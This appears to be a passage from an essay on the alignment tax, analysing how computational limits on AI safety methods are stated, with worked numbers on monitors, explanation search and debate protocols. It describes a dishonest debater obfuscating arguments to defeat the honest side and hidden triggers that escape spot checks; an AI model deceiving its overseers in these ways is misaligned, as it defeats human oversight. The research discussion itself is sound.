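| Logarithmic factor | C · log₂ C | 8.2 × 10^13 | 41 | 48 |
| Polynomial | C² | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Fixed budget | 10^13 | 10^13 | 5 | 0.05 |

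For a single token, the polynomial limit allows about 13 times the computation used to train GPT-3. A cluster that performs 10^18 FLOPs a second would take 46 days to do that much computation, but two microseconds to run the model itself.

That figure also depends on the unit. If we count in trillions of FLOPs, C is 2 and its square is 4, so the same rule allows only 4 × 10^12 FLOPs. The hidden constant has to compensate for the change of unit, so "at most C²" doesn't set a limit for a particular model until someone states the constant. The logarithmic factor and the factor that shrinks towards 1 have the same problem, but a percentage doesn't, because it is the same in any unit.

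The overhead can also be large at realistic model sizes even when the factor shrinks. If the safety method took 100 × C^0.9 FLOPs, its computation as a fraction of the model's would fall towards zero as models grew. But at C = 2 × 10^12 it would use almost six times as much computation as the model, and it would use less than the model only for models that use more than 10^20 FLOPs per token, 50 million times as much as this one.

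A fixed budget is easy to enforce but suits only one size of model. The budget in the table is too small to run the larger model even once. ARC's estimation contest avoided this problem by raising its budget along with the number of weights, which in practice made the budget a constant multiple of the compute needed to run the model.

### What counts as competitive

This overhead is called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax* includes developer time and lost performance as well as computation. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system eliminates all of its performance.

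Christiano had already set a demanding standard in a February 2017 essay. He would count a strategy as a success if the share of resources that goes to alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful, which corresponds to the factor that shrinks towards 1. He guessed that such methods exist but thought it quite plausible that the overhead would instead stay at a fixed percentage.

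He was so strict partly because people can often tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but can hardly ever tell how far an uncompetitive one falls short. If a safety proposal forbids some training technique, for example, how far it falls short depends on how useful that technique turns out to be.

ARC later used a looser standard, accepting a tax of 100%. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, seems much stricter. He writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a cheaper one.

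Leike defines the tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned model's performance on a task. A model that has to generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% if a model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but this counts the original answer as well. Counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%. Even a simple definition has to specify whether it limits total computation or only the extra computation.

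The alignment tax can also be negative. OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and human raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The product that a safe system has to compete with is therefore not always an "unaligned baseline".

Computation is only one part of competitiveness, and a limit stated in FLOPs does not measure whether a method will be ready in time. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* calls this date competitiveness and separates it from performance and cost. It rates training AI systems to have human values as very good on performance and fairly good on cost but bad on date, because getting it right would probably take longer than other proposals.

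### When a large overhead is worth paying

According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax and finding ways to pay it, for instance by coordinating so that no developer gains by skipping it. A strict limit makes sense mainly for the first response. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, accordingly adopts a definition of success that doesn't require keeping up with extremely incautious developers. He also wants to leave open giving up some of the benefits of AI for safety.

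Leike accepts a large tax where the AI system isn't competing for customers. Suppose that developers use AI systems to do alignment research, and that without any tax this research would take 1% as much computation as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000% raises that to 11%. Leike concludes that a factor of 10 or even 100 could be acceptable, though at 100 the research would take about as much computation as developing the model. The argument also assumes that the tax doesn't rise much with each generation, because otherwise the increases compound.

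High stakes can justify a computationally intensive check on a few outputs. A check that takes 1,000 times as much computation as an answer adds 10% to total computation if the developer applies it to one answer in 10,000. This works for decisions that people can recognise as important in advance, such as whether to give a system access to a power grid. It works less well against a hidden trigger, which could be in any input.

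The case for a large overhead is strongest when someone can enforce it. Christiano expected society to accept some loss of efficiency, but thought each increase would make coordination harder, especially between countries. In its work on distinguishing mechanisms, the Alignment Research Center notes that methods such as debate may fail by becoming uncompetitive rather than by producing a dangerous system. But a large enough gap in competitiveness "may be catastrophic without coordination", because others would deploy the dangerous system instead.

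### Training, running and human labour

The 100% that ARC accepts compares finding an explanation with training the model, while the 10% that worries Leike refers to computation at run time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains the trillion-weight model with 10^26 FLOPs and the model produces 10^15 tokens over its lifetime. Running it takes 2 × 10^27 FLOPs, 20 times as much as training. A 100% tax on training adds about 5% to the model's lifetime computation, while a 10% tax on running adds about 10%. If the model produced only 10^12 tokens, running it would take 2 × 10^24 FLOPs, and the same tax on training would nearly double its lifetime computation.

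Some costs hardly depend on the model's size. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. This cost is additive, so it falls as a percentage of the model's development cost as models grow. He adds that the same techniques will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so the trend may not continue.

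Human labour needs its own limit, because people don't become faster when computers do. If the developer wanted one minute of human attention for every million tokens, 10^15 tokens would require a billion minutes, or about 8,300 people working full time for a year. Even a small fixed amount of labour per token makes the required workforce grow in proportion to the amount of text.

The length of an explanation is a further cost. An explanation as long as the weights doubles the storage, which is usually tolerable.

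### What the constant may depend on

A limit of "a constant times the model's running time" can mean two different things:

- For every model M, there is a constant k such that the method takes at most k × Time(M).
- There is a constant k such that, for every model M, the method takes at most k × Time(M).

If k may depend on the model, every method that eventually finishes meets the limit. For example, running a network on all of its 100-bit inputs takes 2^100 forward passes, so k = 2^100 is enough. The limit excludes brute-force search only if the same k applies to all models.

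The order of the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") matters in ARC's matching sampling principle, which allows a different estimator for each architecture. If an architecture reads n random bits and the constant in O(Time(M)/ε²) may depend on the architecture, an estimator can run the network on all 2^n inputs and still meet the time limit, with perfect accuracy.

The loophole also affects the universal version, in which one estimator handles every program that runs for at most a million steps. Such a program can read at most a million bits, so exhaustive search takes at most 2^1,000,000 runs. Because that number is a constant, exhaustive search satisfies the O(1/ε²) limit, which ARC obviously doesn't intend. One repair is to replace the million steps with a variable t and require an estimator that takes at most k × t/ε² steps, with the same k for every t.

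ARC's version for trained networks has a similar dependence. It requires every training algorithm to have an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run, but the explaining algorithm can be different for each training algorithm. If researchers had to invent a new one each time, most of the work would be in inventing them, which the limit doesn't count. A stronger version would require a single explaining algorithm that accepts any training algorithm as input.

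Christiano's 2017 goal had the same weaker order. For each research programme that might produce powerful AI, he wanted a recipe that turned its results into a safe, competitive system. Wei Dai objected that having recipes for programmes A and B doesn't guarantee one for a system that combines them. Christiano hoped to handle A, then B, then the combination, choosing the cases developers were most likely to deploy. He expected that someone who could handle A and B separately could usually handle the combination too.

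A constant can also hide any quantity that the statement holds fixed, as in the theorem on wide random networks, where depth stays fixed while width grows. Conversation length is a more everyday example. Suppose a monitor as large as the model rereads the whole conversation after each new token and stores nothing between readings. In a 10,000-token conversation, it processes about 50 million tokens, 5,000 times as many as the model. At 100,000 tokens, the factor is 50,000. If the conversation's length is fixed and only the model's size varies, both factors are constants. If the same monitor reads the conversation only once, at the end, its overhead is about 100% at any length.

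### Finding a solution within the limit

A limit on how fast a solution runs doesn't restrict the search for it. Exhaustive search for a 1,000-bit program takes up to 2^1000 attempts, even if the program itself runs in a millisecond. A statement about usable methods therefore also has to limit either the search's running time or the amount of new information the search has to find.

Christiano limits information by asking for a recipe that strengthens the Fermat test and takes fewer parameters than the test. He thinks the most promising candidate is a randomised form of the AKS test, which replaces the number a in the Fermat test with a + X, where X is an unknown.

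This helps because, when n is prime, n divides every coefficient of (1 + X)^n except the first and last. The composite number 561 passes the Fermat test, but its coefficient of X³ is 29,269,240, which leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561. The full expansion has n + 1 coefficients, too many to compute when n is large. Setting X^r = 1 for some small r combines them into r coefficients, and composite numbers still fail with high probability.

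Meeting this limit isn't enough for a recipe to succeed, because one test may be easier to learn by gradient descent than the other. A limit on parameters is only a proxy for a limit on training time, though it is easier to reason about.

### Debate: limiting the honest side

In problems with several participants, a limit also has to specify whose computation it covers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. In their theoretical model, the judge is limited to polynomial time and the debaters have unlimited time. If both debaters play optimally, the judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving the problem directly would take exponential time.

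Real debaters have limited computation, and the limit may hurt the honest one more. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and a dishonest debater claims x is prime. It splits the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn that x is composite, but can't tell which of the ten claims is false without factoring x. If it has to choose one to dispute, it will be wrong nine times out of ten, and it has to guess again whenever its opponent splits the range further. Beth Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

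*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets separate limits for the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge has a much smaller time limit and a separate limit on how many human judgements it can request.

Their protocols apply to a computation of T steps that uses S units of memory and asks people questions of length l:

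| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination, uncertain judgements | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

In repeated halving, one debater states what the computer's memory contained halfway through the computation. The other picks the half it believes contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty rounds are enough to narrow a million steps down to one, which the judge checks. In cross-examination, one debater writes out the whole computation and the other points to a mistake. Participants can also question separate copies of a debater, which have to give consistent answers without communicating.

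If the trillion-weight model reasons for a million tokens, it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOPs. With a hidden constant of 1 and one step per token, the honest debater's limit is 20 times that. The factor of 20 comes from the logarithm of the number of steps, so a larger model doesn't increase it.

The last protocol allows for human judgements that vary from person to person. K measures how sensitive the computation is to them. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that K can be as large as T in the worst case, and the protocol saves work only when K is well below √T.

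The hidden constant is large even when K is 1. To settle one disputed judgement, the published protocol takes

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

samples of human opinion, after which the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time. The version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants, and a tighter analysis might reduce them a lot. As printed, though, "a number of human judgements that does not grow with T" is compatible with more judgements than most computations would need without a debate.

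People supply these judgements only during training. When the trained model answers a real question, the debate runs without human judgements, and the developer trusts the answer unless the opponent objects. If the opponent is as large as the model and reads the model's whole argument once, running the opponent adds about 100% computational overhead to every use.

The 2023 theorems cover only computations that people could check by reading a complete, polynomial-length record. The follow-up, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), deals with arguments that debaters split into smaller claims. The honest side now assigns a probability to every claim instead of choosing one to dispute. In the example with ten ranges, it could give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. An opponent that also can't factor x has no efficient way to tell these probabilities from better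 ones, so it can't exploit them. For q claims, such obfuscation can cause an error of at most 1/q², or 1% for ten claims.

If small errors in the answers don't change the conclusion, the honest debater needs only about as much computation as its opponent. The earlier protocols set the honest debater's limit relative to the problem and put no limit on the dishonest debater. The new protocol sets the honest debater's limit relative to its opponent's computation, which is closer to how developers would train them, since both would usually be copies of the same model.
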